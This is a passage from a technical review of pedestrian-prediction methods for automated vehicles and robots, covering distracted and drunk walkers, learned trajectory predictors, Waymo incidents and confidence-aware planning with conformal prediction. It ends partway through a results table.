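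People mostly misjudged the situation when a car in the far lane yielded and they applied its message to the near lane, where the cars were not yielding. In these conflicts, "Walk" misled people more often than "Braking", even though participants rated messages like "Walk" as more useful. Ye and colleagues counted people as misled if they spent unusually little time looking at the dangerous car and waiting for it, so the exact rates depend on the thresholds for those times.

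Such a signal both helps and complicates prediction. The car must forecast behaviour that its own display is changing, and the change depends on whether the person is looking and on what the other cars are showing.

### Alcohol

In 2024, the latest year with official US figures on alcohol, traffic crashes killed 7,080 pedestrians. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026), the driver or the pedestrian had alcohol in their system in 43 per cent of the fatal crashes. That figure includes crashes in which only the driver had been drinking, so it is not the share of dead pedestrians who had been drinking.

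The National Safety Council, an American non-profit, counts only crashes in which alcohol impaired someone, and separates impaired pedestrians from impaired drivers. In 2024, only the pedestrian was impaired in 22 per cent of fatal pedestrian crashes, only the driver in 11 per cent, and both in 5 per cent. About 27 per cent therefore involved an impaired pedestrian.

That is close to the 29 per cent reported in *US Pedestrian Deaths Fall Second Straight Year*, from the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road safety offices. The figure is the share of pedestrians aged 16 and over who died in 2023 with a blood alcohol concentration of at least 0.08 per cent, the legal limit for driving in most states. The share may be shrinking, since GHSA's *US Pedestrian Deaths Fall Third Straight Year* reports less alcohol impairment among pedestrians in nearly every age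 group. GHSA (2026) projects 6,732 pedestrian deaths for 2025, but federal alcohol figures for that year are not yet available.

These are shares of only the pedestrians who died, so working out how much alcohol raises the risk would also require knowing how many pedestrians had been drinking at the same hours and in the same places. That number is surely higher at night, and according to NHTSA's *Pedestrians*, 76 per cent of the 2024 deaths happened in the dark.

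Crash records also contain little about how a drunk person moved before the collision, which is what a predictor has to forecast. To cross safely, a person has to estimate when the next vehicle will arrive, choose a long enough gap and walk steadily, and alcohol could interfere with any of these steps. The phone experiments are a poor substitute for evidence on drunk pedestrians, because the people in Leeds seem to have put the phone task aside when a gap was short, and a drunk person can't suspend the effects of alcohol.

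### Why lowering β is not enough

The obvious way to represent a distracted or drunk pedestrian in the Boltzmann model is to lower the rationality coefficient, β. Ma and colleagues found that people under mental load respond less to the car's arrival time, and in the Boltzmann formula, halving the difference in value between crossing and waiting has the same effect as halving β. A lower β therefore gives a reasonable account of whether someone deep in conversation will cross in a particular gap in traffic. But the formula doesn't include decision time, so it cannot capture the slower response.

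Most of the other effects shift behaviour in a consistent direction. A walker with a low β is as likely to start too early as too late, if both mistakes are equally bad, but phone use mostly makes people start later and walk more slowly, and hurrying does the opposite. If a designer fits one β to both groups, their shifts partly cancel out and the forecast becomes wider without becoming accurate for either group. Phone use also adds some randomness, as the doubled spread of starting times in Leeds shows, so a good model would need to change both the centre and the width of its forecast.

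A late start is a particular problem for inverse planning, because standing still is also evidence of what a person intends. As a rough illustration, suppose that nine out of ten people standing at a green light intend to cross, and that their waits follow an exponential distribution with the average reaction times from Maribor, 2.1 seconds without a phone and 3.0 seconds with one. The others stay where they are. If a person with a phone is still standing there after six seconds, a predictor that assumes they are attentive gives a 34 per cent probability that they intend to cross. A predictor that accounts for the phone gives 55 per cent. The first predictor overestimates the chance that the road will stay clear because it treats not having noticed the light as not wanting to cross.

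Distracted pedestrians also tend to follow others. If several of them follow one person who misjudges a gap, they all make the same mistake at once. A model that adds separate noise to each pedestrian's path would assign this a very low probability. The movements of the person in front may predict what the others will do next better than their own destinations do.

### How much phones add to deaths

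In a 2019 review, New York City's Department of Transportation found little concrete evidence that pedestrians' use of devices contributes significantly to deaths and injuries.

The experiments are compatible with that conclusion. They measure late starts, missed glances and short safety margins only as proxies for collisions, and people partly compensate. In Leeds, the phone task reduced people's safety margins but did not increase the share of crossings that were too late for the gap. Drivers also brake, but the simulated cars in Leeds never did.

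Some of the alarming numbers are doubtful. Gruden and colleagues cite an estimate of more than two million pedestrian injuries related to mobile phones in the United States in 2010. NHTSA estimates that all traffic crashes in 2024 injured 71,635 pedestrians. Unless traffic injuries have fallen enormously since 2010, vehicles caused only a small part of those two million.

Counting phones among the dead would not settle the matter either. If 15 per cent of pedestrians are using a phone or headphones at any moment, about 15 per cent of those killed would be using one even if it made no difference to their risk. A count could also miss many cases because reading a message, unlike drinking alcohol, can't be detected by a blood test after a crash. Inattention in general clearly does matter. Ma and colleagues note that failing to look properly was the most common contributory factor that British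 authorities assigned to pedestrians in fatal and serious collisions between 2018 and 2022. However, pedestrians can also fail to look when they aren't using a phone.

A low death toll would weaken the case for banning phones at crossings, but predictors would still need to handle the pedestrians who use them. At the rates seen in Athens and Olomouc, six or seven of every hundred pedestrians a car passes at crossings will be looking at a screen or holding one.

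## How current pedestrian predictors treat unusual walkers

Developers have two main alternatives to assuming that every pedestrian is sensible and fully informed. They can keep the assumption of a goal but add human limits, such as poor judgement of distance and slow reactions, or they can drop the goal and train a neural network on recordings of people walking. Both approaches capture behaviour that the Boltzmann model misses, but neither has yet been shown to handle someone who staggers, falls or never looks up.

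### A simulated pedestrian with human limits

Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) took the first approach in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*. They built a simulated pedestrian based on computational rationality, the theory that people do as well as they can within the limits of their senses, minds and bodies. The model runs in CARLA, a driving simulator for training and testing self-driving software, so it does not make forecasts inside a car. But software that trains among simulated pedestrians will learn to expect real ones to behave the same way.

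The pedestrian's goal is to reach the far end of a marked crosswalk. It earns 40 points for getting there and loses 120 for a collision. It also loses 0.02 points for every tenth of a second, 3 for coming within 3 metres of a vehicle, 0.5 for running and 0.1 for stepping back. Walking and standing carry no extra penalty. A further reward of 5 points, spread along the crosswalk, makes training more stable.

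Wang and colleagues chose these values and acknowledge that the behaviour partly depends on them. If only the reward of 40 for crossing safely and the penalty of 120 for a collision are counted, a pedestrian with no other way across would do best to accept any collision risk below 25 per cent, a threshold hardly anyone would accept on a real road.

Every 0.3 seconds the pedestrian chooses whether to stand, walk, run or step back. It has information on only the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, up to 70 metres away, and it estimates their distance from a viewing angle that contains random error. From an eye height of 1.6 metres, the road beneath a car 10 metres away is about 9 degrees below eye level, but at 70 metres it is only 1.3 degrees below, so the same error in the angle causes a far larger error in the estimated distance of the farther car. A Kalman filter, a standard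 method for combining noisy measurements, turns successive distances into estimates of each vehicle's position, speed and acceleration. When the pedestrian changes its action, its body responds after a random delay that averages 0.35 seconds.

The pedestrian learned when to cross by reinforcement learning, not from hand-written rules. It repeatedly tried to cross at randomly chosen crosswalks among 35 to 45 vehicles with target speeds of 20 to 50 km/h. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, adjusts the policy in small steps to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Wang and colleagues stopped the cars from yielding to pedestrians during training, so that the pedestrian could not count on them to do so, and gave it no information about traffic lights.

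They then looked for ten behaviours that earlier studies had found in people. The trained pedestrian often hesitated at the kerb. After a long wait, it accepted gaps it had refused at first. It was more likely to accept longer gaps. When two cars were the same number of seconds away, it stepped out more readily in front of the faster one, which was farther away. It set off earlier when a yielding car approached slowly or stopped well short of the crosswalk. Once in the road, it sometimes retreated to the kerb, and it ran or stepped back more often when a car was close. It usually crossed in one go when traffic was light, but paused partway more often in denser traffic.

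These results mostly match human behaviour only in direction. The simulated pedestrian's odds of hesitating rose almost twelvefold with each step from low to medium to high traffic, and its odds of retreating rose nearly threefold, but Wang and colleagues did not check these figures against human rates. Its odds of running rose by only about 10 per cent per step, which could be chance. For gaps and yielding cars, they had human data from an earlier experiment. The simulated pedestrian showed the same patterns as people, but its timing differed, partly because the starting positions and the cars' movements were different.

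In 10,000 test crossings, the pedestrian had a collision 7.5 per cent of the time, compared with 23.3 per cent for CARLA's built-in walker. That is a large improvement, but at that rate a person who crossed ten roads a day would still have about five collisions a week. The reward values and traffic that does not yield probably both contribute to the collisions.

### Someone who never looks

The simulated pedestrian has limited vision, but it never looks away from the traffic. It gets a new estimate of the traffic in every lane about three times a second, whereas the phone users in Maribor looked mostly at the screen. Like some phone users in Leeds, it might let a gap go by and then cross in a shorter one, but only because it misjudged a distance or grew impatient. Wang and colleagues note that their model leaves out gaze, and they leave differences in attention to future work.

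The model could probably represent a pedestrian who is looking at a phone. If a designer withheld the distance measurements for a few seconds, the Kalman filter would have to extrapolate from the last ones, much as a person does after glancing up and returning to the screen. The pedestrian would have no information about a car that came into range after the last glance.

A designer could try to simulate impairment by increasing the noise and lengthening the delay, but the result depends on whether the designer does this before or after training. If the designer does it before training, the pedestrian would learn to make up for its poor judgement, perhaps by waiting for longer gaps, and would behave like someone who knows exactly how drunk he is. If the designer does it after training, the pedestrian would rely on its judgement as if it were still sober, which is probably closer to how many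 drunk people behave. The pedestrian could not stagger sideways or fall in either case, because it can only move forwards and backwards along the crosswalk.

Wang and colleagues' model does worst with atypical pedestrians. Every simulated pedestrian has the goal of crossing at a marked crosswalk, and they list jaywalking among the situations they do not cover. Herzberg, who crossed away from a crosswalk, would also fall outside this model.

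Assuming that pedestrians watch the traffic can also affect how a car drives. *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* (Amann, Probst and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner that slows a car to encourage a waiting pedestrian to cross. The planner estimates the chance of crossing from the time until the car arrives and how that time is changing. For a car that is 3 seconds away and holding its speed, the formulas give a chance of 7 to 8 per cent each time the pedestrian reassesses the situation. When the car is 1 second away, the part of the estimate that depends on arrival time is below 1 per cent. But a pedestrian who has not looked up is just as likely to step out when the car is 1 second away as when it is 3 seconds away, and won't notice it slowing down.

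### Learning from recordings

A network trained on recordings can predict pedestrians' movements without anyone specifying what they want or how well they see. Li, Feng and Krueger (2026), in *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces*, trained such a network on 537 walks by 51 people in virtual reality. The participants crossed a street modelled on Delft's shopping streets, with no lanes or crosswalks, as one or two automated shuttles approached at 15 km/h. The network uses two seconds of a person's movement to predict their position over the next two.

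Li and colleagues measured its accuracy with two standard metrics. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions over the whole forecast. Final displacement error (FDE) is the distance between them at the end of the forecast, here two seconds ahead.

| Information given to the network | ADE | FDE | Change in FDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement and distance to the shuttles | 7.09 cm | 23.90 cm | – |
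| The same, plus head direction | 6.91 cm | 23.19 cm | −3.0% |
| The same, plus gaze direction | 6.81 cm | 22.95 cm | −4.0% |
| The same, plus context | 6.90 cm | 22.66 cm | −5.2% |
| The same, plus gaze direction and context | 6.62 cm | 21.88 cm | −8.5% |
| The same, plus whether the person is looking at a shuttle | 7.14 cm | 24.12 cm | +0.9% |

Adding context slightly increased the error for forecasts up to a second ahead, when recent movement is already a good guide, and reduced it for longer forecasts. This context consisted of the shuttle's angle of approach, whether it yielded or displayed a signal, and the number and spacing of shuttles. Gaze helped most when the shuttle came diagonally from behind and people had to turn their eyes to find it. Head direction, which a car's cameras can estimate more easily, gave about three-quarters of the benefit of gaze direction. The best version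 did worse than the basic one mainly when people suddenly changed their path.

The gain from combining gaze and context is statistically reliable, but at 2 centimetres over two seconds, it would rarely change what a shuttle should do.

Giving the network a label for whether a person was looking at a shuttle made its forecasts slightly worse, which is surprising because this is the first thing a designer would want to know about a distracted pedestrian. Li and colleagues suggest that the label discards useful detail about how the gaze moves. Another likely reason is that hardly anyone in the experiment ignored the shuttles. Participants waited 5.5 seconds on average before crossing and spent 4.4 of them looking at a shuttle. The study therefore provides little evidence about how useful the label would be for people looking at their phones.

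The participants also had instructions to reach a marked goal safely. The network contains no explicit goal, but everyone in its training data pursued one sensibly, so it probably predicts that everyone else will do the same.

### Less orderly streets

Recordings of real traffic include more unusual behaviour. *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (Bokkasam, Gangisetty and colleagues, 2025) introduces IDD-PeD, a dataset of about 5,000 pedestrians selected from more than 100 hours of video filmed from cars in dense Indian traffic. Its labels show who was jaywalking, weaving between vehicles or distracted, for example by a phone. The paper compares how existing predictors perform on IDD-PeD and on PIE and JAAD, two older datasets from streets with signals and crosswalks.

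One task was to predict whether someone would cross, one to two seconds in advance. A common score for this is the AUC, the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen person who crosses as more likely to cross than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. PCPA, the best predictor on IDD-PeD, scored 0.71 on that dataset, compared with 0.86 on PIE and 0.79 on JAAD. MaskPCPA, a more recent predictor that equalled or beat PCPA's AUC on the older datasets, scored 0.61 on IDD-PeD. Darkness lowered PCPA's score from 0.74 to 0.65 and that of another predictor, I3D, from 0.65 to 0.51.

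Bokkasam and colleagues measured the error in predicted paths up to 1.5 seconds ahead as the mean squared error, in squared pixels of the video image. The most accurate network, SGNet, had an error of 88 on PIE, 197 on JAAD and 310 on IDD-PeD. On IDD-PeD, its error was 289 when the pedestrian stayed in full view and 411 when something partly hid them. The largest difference was between pedestrians who did not interact with the car (227) and those who did (581).

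Some of these differences probably come from the camera. An error of half a metre covers more pixels when the pedestrian is close, and people who interact with a car tend to be close to it. The car was also stationary in many of the PIE recordings, which makes prediction easier. AUC does not depend on pixel distances, and interaction lowered it only from 0.73 to 0.69 for PCPA. Interacting pedestrians seem harder to predict, but the gap between 227 and 581 probably exaggerates the difference.

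Learned models have an advantage with atypical pedestrians if their behaviour is common locally. A network trained on streets full of jaywalkers can learn to expect jaywalking without an engineer specifying it. It is less clear how well these models handle distraction. Bokkasam and colleagues labelled it, but broke down the errors only by visibility, lighting, signals and interaction. If the same share of their pedestrians were looking at a screen as in Athens, the dataset would contain about 300 of them, with about 210 in the 70 per cent used for training. That might be enough to learn that phone users start late, but not how this varies with the speed of the traffic, the time of day and the behaviour of other people. There would be far fewer people who were visibly drunk, and perhaps nobody who fell.

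### How averages hide rare failures

SGNet's overall error of 310 is much lower than its error of 581 on test cases that involved interaction. Judging by the three numbers, only about 23 per cent of the cases did, so the average is closer to the error of 227 on the rest. Rarer behaviour affects the average even less.

Suppose that 6 per cent of pedestrians are looking at a phone, and a predictor misses their positions by 1 metre on average and everyone else's by 20 centimetres. Its average error is 24.8 centimetres. An engineer then changes the predictor, which cuts the error for attentive people to 15 centimetres but raises it to 1.5 metres for phone users. The average error falls to 23.1 centimetres, so the new version scores better on a benchmark even though its error is 50 per cent larger for the people least likely to notice the car.

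The effect also shapes what networks learn. Training usually optimises the average fit over all examples, so a slight improvement on thousands of ordinary walkers counts for more than a large one on a handful of unusual ones. In the shuttle study, the network was also limited to a single bell-shaped distribution for each future position. If a person is equally likely to stop or keep going, the best-fitting distribution is centred between the two possible positions, where the person is unlikely to be.

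Some scoring methods make failures even harder to see. SGNet produces 20 possible paths, and its score counts only the one closest to the path the person actually took. A car has to choose its speed before it knows which of the 20 is right. When Li and colleagues scored their basic network this way too, its final error dropped from 23.9 to 11.2 centimetres without any change to the network.

### A toddler who fell in front of a Waymo

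Waymo's robotaxis encounter unusual pedestrians every day. On the morning of 28 August 2026, a two-year-old girl fell while crossing a street in San Francisco with her father, Ben Fisher. In *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026), Fisher said that a Waymo waiting at a stop sign began to move into the intersection just as his daughter stumbled. He rushed forward with her stroller to get between her and the car, which stopped about 13 feet (4 metres) away. He told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that the car seemed to have detected them and was signalling that it would yield, but that he hadn't waited to see whether it would stop. He believed his daughter could easily have died.

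Waymo disputes this. It says its sensors had detected both pedestrians and that the car had stopped before Fisher pushed the stroller in front of it.

The two accounts agree that the car detected the family and stopped without hitting anyone. They differ on whether it stopped before he stepped in, which the car's recordings should settle. The recordings might also show why the car moved off, if it did. A predictor that forecast the girl would keep walking would also have forecast a clear crosswalk within seconds, and a fall would have made that forecast wrong. But cars also creep forward at stop signs for other reasons, and the published accounts don't show which explanation is right.

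### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account from March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign. She then crossed quickly between that car and a large SUV stopped in front of it, into the path of the Waymo coming the other way. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph and braked before it hit her. She reported minor injuries. Police said she had entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026).

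Waymo says the car slowed to less than 6 mph before hitting the child, according to Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026). Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that, according to the company's own model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. This is a fair point about reaction time, but it leaves open whether a careful driver would have been going 17 mph there in the first place.

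The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15-mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) before the point of impact. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 17 mph to 6 takes more distance than stopping from 15. On Waymo's figures, a car doing 15 mph would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had braked equally hard from the same distance.

A model that infers people's goals from their movements can't help with a child the car has not yet detected. To slow down in advance, the car would have needed to expect that a child might run out from between the queuing cars. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened the regulator's own investigation, which will examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby.

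### What the public records leave out

None of these documents describes what Waymo's software predicted. The NTSB's preliminary account describes how the car and the girl moved, and the board had not yet determined a probable cause. Waymo's crash report to NHTSA, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, mentions hard braking but no forecast. The company has publicly described its prediction models only in general terms, such as their combination of fast and slow "thinking" (Jones, 2025, *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*).

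Outsiders usually lack the data to tell whether a car stopped because it correctly predicted what a pedestrian would do or because it braked hard after getting it wrong. The Tempe crash is instructive because Uber gave the NTSB a second-by-second record of how its software classified the pedestrian and what paths it predicted, and the board published it.

Waymo reported that, over about 127 million miles without a human driver, its cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. It also reported 81 per cent fewer injury crashes of any kind and 90 per cent fewer with serious injuries. Waymo makes these comparisons itself, but releases the data and methods so that others can check them. According to Waymo's *New Study*, the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* has accepted a paper by the company that compares 11 types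 of crash.

The 92 per cent reduction means 48 fewer crashes, so human drivers would have had about 52 and Waymo had about four. That is a large reduction even allowing for chance, but four crashes are too few to show how well the cars handle any particular kind of pedestrian. All four could have involved a group for whom the cars were no safer than human drivers, if that group would have accounted for no more than about 8 per cent of the 52.

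The figures also leave out near misses, such as those with pedestrians and cyclists in a CNN investigation that Maxwell (2026) describes in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*. They exclude the case of the toddler in San Francisco too, whichever account is right. Regulators would need the software's forecasts from near misses as well as crashes to learn how often it misjudges people who fall, stagger or never look up.

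## A drone that trusts its model less when a walker surprises it

A prediction system can detect its errors about a person long before an investigator does, by comparing each forecast with what the person does next. Fisac and colleagues built this check into the software of a small four-rotor drone that shares a room with a walker. The software assumes that the walker is heading straight for a known goal. When the walker does something else, the software widens its forecast and the drone keeps further away.

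### β as confidence in the model

In the Boltzmann model, a low β normally describes an irrational person, but Fisac and colleagues take it to mean that the drone's model now predicts the person's movements less well, and they call β "model confidence". Suppose someone on the way to a door walks around spilled coffee that is missing from the drone's map. The detour is sensible, but it counts as a mistake on that map, so β has to fall to account for it.

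On this reading, the software does not have to identify why its forecasts are failing. β can fall whether the walker is reading a phone, drunk or fetching a glove, and the drone can be more careful in each case.

The software keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β, spaced on a logarithmic scale. Fisac and colleagues use so few because the update has to run in real time. After every movement, Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities:

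P(β, after the step) is proportional to P(step, given β) × P(β, before the step)

The same update can also estimate the walker's goal if the software keeps a probability for each combination of goal and β. If the walker turns from one known goal toward another, the software can shift probability to the new goal and keep β high. β falls only when none of the known goals explains the movement well.

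### What one sidestep does

A small grid shows the size of the effect. A walker is 3 metres from the goal and can step half a metre forward, back, left or right. Each step costs its own length plus the remaining distance to the goal, so a step forward costs 3.0 metres, a step to either side 3.54 and a step back 4.0. To keep the sums short, the software considers only three values of β. The formula gives a step to the left a probability of 25 per cent at β = 0.05, 23 per cent at β = 1 and 0.4 per cent at β = 10.

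The walker has come straight so far, so the software puts 98 per cent on β = 10, 1.5 per cent on β = 1 and 0.5 per cent on β = 0.05. Then the walker steps to the left. The probability of β = 10 drops to 48 per cent, and after a second step to the left it is below 1 per cent. The forecast of the next step changes accordingly:

| Walker's movement so far | Average estimate of β | Forward | Left | Right | Back |
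|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 9.8 | 97.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| One step to the left | 5.2 | 65.8% | 11.7% | 13.5% | 9.0% |
| Two steps to the left | 0.8 | 35.1% | 21.1% | 26.3% | 17.6% |

A drone that accepts a collision risk of up to 1 per cent could at first fly close to the walker on either side or behind. After the walker sidesteps once, all four neighbouring positions are too risky.

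The drop is this fast only because the software lets old evidence fade. Without fading, 20 straight steps would push the probability of β = 10 so close to 1 that it would take about four sidesteps in a row to change the estimate much. Fisac and colleagues therefore let the probabilities drift back towards equality between observations. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) give a simple version in which a small fixed share of the belief returns to its starting values at each step. If that share were 2 per cent in the grid, the probability of β = 10 would level off at about 98 per cent, however long the walker went straight.

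### From forecast to flight path

To predict further ahead, the software applies the formula again from every place the walker might have reached and adds up the probabilities for each future moment. The drone then needs a path that avoids the places where the walker is likely to be.

Fisac and colleagues treat a square 30 centimetres wide around the person as a collision zone at any height. They enlarge this zone by the greatest distance the drone can drift from its planned path, which a method called FaSTrack computes in advance. The planner rejects any point on a path where the probability of a collision exceeds 1 per cent.

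That limit applies to each moment separately. Fisac and colleagues estimate the risk of a whole flight as the risk at its worst moment. They acknowledge that this is optimistic, since the true risk is at least that high, but argue that the drone replans all the time and can correct a path that turns out to be riskier. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) instead adds up the risks of all the moments, which gives an upper bound. For a path with 20 moments at 1 per cent each, the first method gives 1 per cent and the second gives 20 per cent. The true risk is somewhere between the two, probably nearer 1 per cent if the risks all come from the same possible movement of the walker.

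Fisac and colleagues describe the result as a probabilistic safety certificate. Its guarantee about the drone's own drift covers the worst case, but its guarantee about the walker holds only if people move as the formula predicts for some mixture of the β values, which is the assumption in doubt.

### Sixteen walkers and a coffee spill

For the main test, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings and simulated a drone flying through the same space. They compared the drone that estimated β with two that kept β fixed, one at 10 and one at 0.05. For each flight, they measured how close the drone came to the person and how long it took to reach its goal.

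In the first setting, people walked straight to a goal that the software knew. All three drones did about equally well on both measures. The drone with the low β wasn't slower, although Fisac and colleagues had expected it to be.

In the second setting, people had to walk around a coffee spill that was missing from the software's model. The drone that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal sooner than the other two, which both came closer to the person.

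In the third setting, the software's list had two goals. People walked to one, then the other, and then back to their starting point, which was not on the list. The three drones kept similar distances from them, but the one that estimated β was several seconds faster.

These results show that estimating β can improve caution or progress without reducing the other, at least in a room with one walker. But the comparison favors the method because the two fixed values are extremes. A drone with β fixed at 1 might have come much closer to matching it. The walkers were also atypical only in that they had an obstacle or a goal that was missing from the software, and none was distracted or impaired.

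### Where low confidence misleads

The drone with the lowest confidence came closer to people than the one that adjusted its confidence. One likely reason is that a model with β near zero predicts that the person will wander at random, and someone who picks each step at random mostly ends up near the starting point. In the grid, four random steps have only a 0.4 per cent chance of taking the walker 2 metres in any given direction. A planner with a 1 per cent limit would therefore treat a spot 2 metres away as safe, even though someone striding towards it, to reach a goal the software does not know, would get there in four steps every time.

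Forecasts can also pass the test just because they are vague. The drone's flying area measured 3.66 by 3.66 metres. If the software considered the walker equally likely to be anywhere in it, the 30-centimetre collision zone would contain 0.7 per cent of the probability wherever the drone went. Without the margin for drift, every path would then pass.

Distracted people do not wander at random, and a low β cannot capture their late starts and slower walking. Fisac and colleagues mention that the software could also infer a person's mode, such as whether a driver is distracted, cautious or aggressive. That would work better, but someone would first have to model how each kind of driver behaves.

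The method also reacts only after the first surprise. Just before the walker in the grid stepped left, the software gave that step a probability of 0.9 per cent, so the drone could have been in the spot the walker moved to. Fisac and colleagues' drone flies at no more than 0.25 metres a second, a quarter of the walker's speed, so it can retreat at most 12.5 centimetres in the half second the walker needs for the step.

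### When the forecast fills the room

Larger robots, and robots in more crowded rooms, have the opposite problem. If every path crosses an area where someone is predicted to be, the robot stops. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

*A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (2018) extended the drone's method to several robots and people. Each robot forecasts people's movements in the same way and plans around the paths of robots with higher priority. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* that robots using such methods had to move slowly because the forecasts took so long to compute, and had dealt with at most two people. Their version simulates 8,192 walkers in parallel on a graphics processor, each with a goal and a β drawn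 from the current belief. It can update one person's forecast about 125 times a second. With five people in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room, it updated their forecasts 11 times a second, and the robot averaged 0.7 metres a second.

With several people in the room, the forecasts covered most of the free space and made the robot too cautious. Lu and colleagues solved this by giving fast movements a probability of almost zero whenever the camera detected that a person was standing still. This frees space around people who are waiting or talking. But it assumes that someone standing still will not suddenly set off, as people do after stopping to read a message. Lu and colleagues also saw some near misses in their experiments, which they attribute to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and the people.

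### Planning for everything a person could do

Another approach is to ignore probabilities and avoid everywhere the person could physically reach. This gives the strongest guarantee, since it holds even for drunk, distracted or atypical people, as long as the designer has the top speed right. But it wastes a lot of space. Someone who walks at 1 metre a second can reach an area of 12.6 square metres within two seconds, and the drone's whole flying area was 13.4 square metres.

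Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, found a compromise. Their software uses the model of the person only to discard actions whose probability falls below a threshold. It then treats all the remaining actions as equally possible and computes everywhere they could lead. (Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the mathematics for computing such sets when time and movement are continuous.)

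This largely removes the problem with random wandering. After one sidestep in the grid, a threshold of 10 per cent would keep the steps forward, left and right and discard the step back. If the software kept allowing steps to the left, its set would include the place 2 metres to the left that the walker reaches in four such steps. The probabilistic forecast gives that place a probability of only about 0.1 per cent, because it treats each step to the left as an independent chance event.

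Bansal and colleagues tested their predictor with a person who walked straight between the two goals in the robot's model. In simulation, a robot using a Bayesian predictor collided with the person because the predictor put too little probability on the space between the goals, while a robot using the new predictor went around the person safely. The Bayesian predictor updated its belief about the goal but kept the spread of its predictions fixed, so the result does not show that Fisac and colleagues' drone would also have crashed.

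Bansal and colleagues' guarantee is weaker than one that covers the full worst case. It holds only if every action that is likely for this person also counts as likely under the robot's current belief, though the exact probabilities can be wrong. A fall would probably break this condition.

They also used their method to calculate how long a robot may need to regain its confidence. In their example, the robot starts out 90 per cent sure that a person is moving at random, although the person is walking roughly straight. Reaching 90 per cent confidence in the correct model takes between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds. The slowest case is someone who keeps veering by 15 degrees, which is just straight enough to count as likely behaviour. A robot that waited until it was sure could therefore be needlessly cautious for more than ten seconds around someone who was behaving normally.

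Nakamura and Bansal applied the idea to cars, predicting the other car's motion with a neural network instead of a goal. When the network predicts badly, their software keeps its best guess but widens the range of steering and acceleration around it, then finds everywhere the other car could go within that range. In a simulated encounter at a junction, a human driver unexpectedly made a U-turn. The software detected the possible collision two seconds earlier than it did without the confidence estimate, and the automated car stopped before the line instead of crashing. The software can still fail if the other driver makes a manoeuvre outside the chosen range.

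More recently, *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Search Framework* (2026) describes an indoor robot that looks up safety values it computed before setting off, instead of forecasting people's movements while it searches for a path.

### Sets calibrated on past errors

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for deciding how wide a forecast should be. An engineer can take any predictor, run it on recorded walks it was not trained on, and measure how far off each forecast is. If there are 100 such errors, for example, a circle around the predicted position with a radius equal to the 96th smallest error will contain a new walker with a probability of at least 95 per cent. This requires no assumption about goals or β, but the new walker must come from the same population as the recorded ones.

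Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, used such circles to steer a car past pedestrians. They wanted the whole trip to be safe with a probability of at least 95 per cent, so they divided the permitted 5 per cent risk among 30 moments. Each circle therefore had to be as wide as the second-largest prediction error in 1,500 recorded trajectories. In 100 runs in the CARLA simulator, the car came closer than the safety distance once, where the guarantee would allow five times.

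The guarantee assumes that pedestrians behave like the recorded ones, that the car does not change what they do, and that the planner always finds a path that avoids the circles. In the simulator, Lindemann and colleagues had to relax the safety constraint so that the planner always had a solution. The experiment therefore supports the method but does not strictly meet the theorem's conditions.

The 95 per cent is also an average over all walkers, so if 3 per cent of them staggered, the circles could miss every one of those and the guarantee would still hold. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) computes similar sets for the future position of each of a person's joints. The same limitation applies to any set calibrated on a mixed population.

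In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) adjust the sets as the robot moves, much as Fisac and colleagues adjust β. Each time someone ends up outside the set, the software lowers the error rate it aims for, which widens later sets. Each time the set contains the person, it raises that rate a little. If the sets are meant to be right 90 per cent of the time, nine hits cancel out one miss. The guarantee holds even if people change their behaviour, but it covers only the long-run average, and only forecasts one step ahead. Someone who begins to stagger could be outside the set several times in a row without breaking the guarantee, as long as enough hits follow.

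Yao, Zhang and colleagues measured how much adaptive sets help when people behave differently from those in training (*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, 2025). They used reinforcement learning to train a simulated robot to cross a 12-by-12-metre area among 20 people. In one test, a fifth of the people could move at up to 2 metres a second, and in another, people walked in tight groups.

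| Robot's use of uncertainty | Collisions, usual crowd | Collisions, some people rushing | Collisions, groups | Travel time, usual crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 25.8% | 28.9% | 12.9 s |
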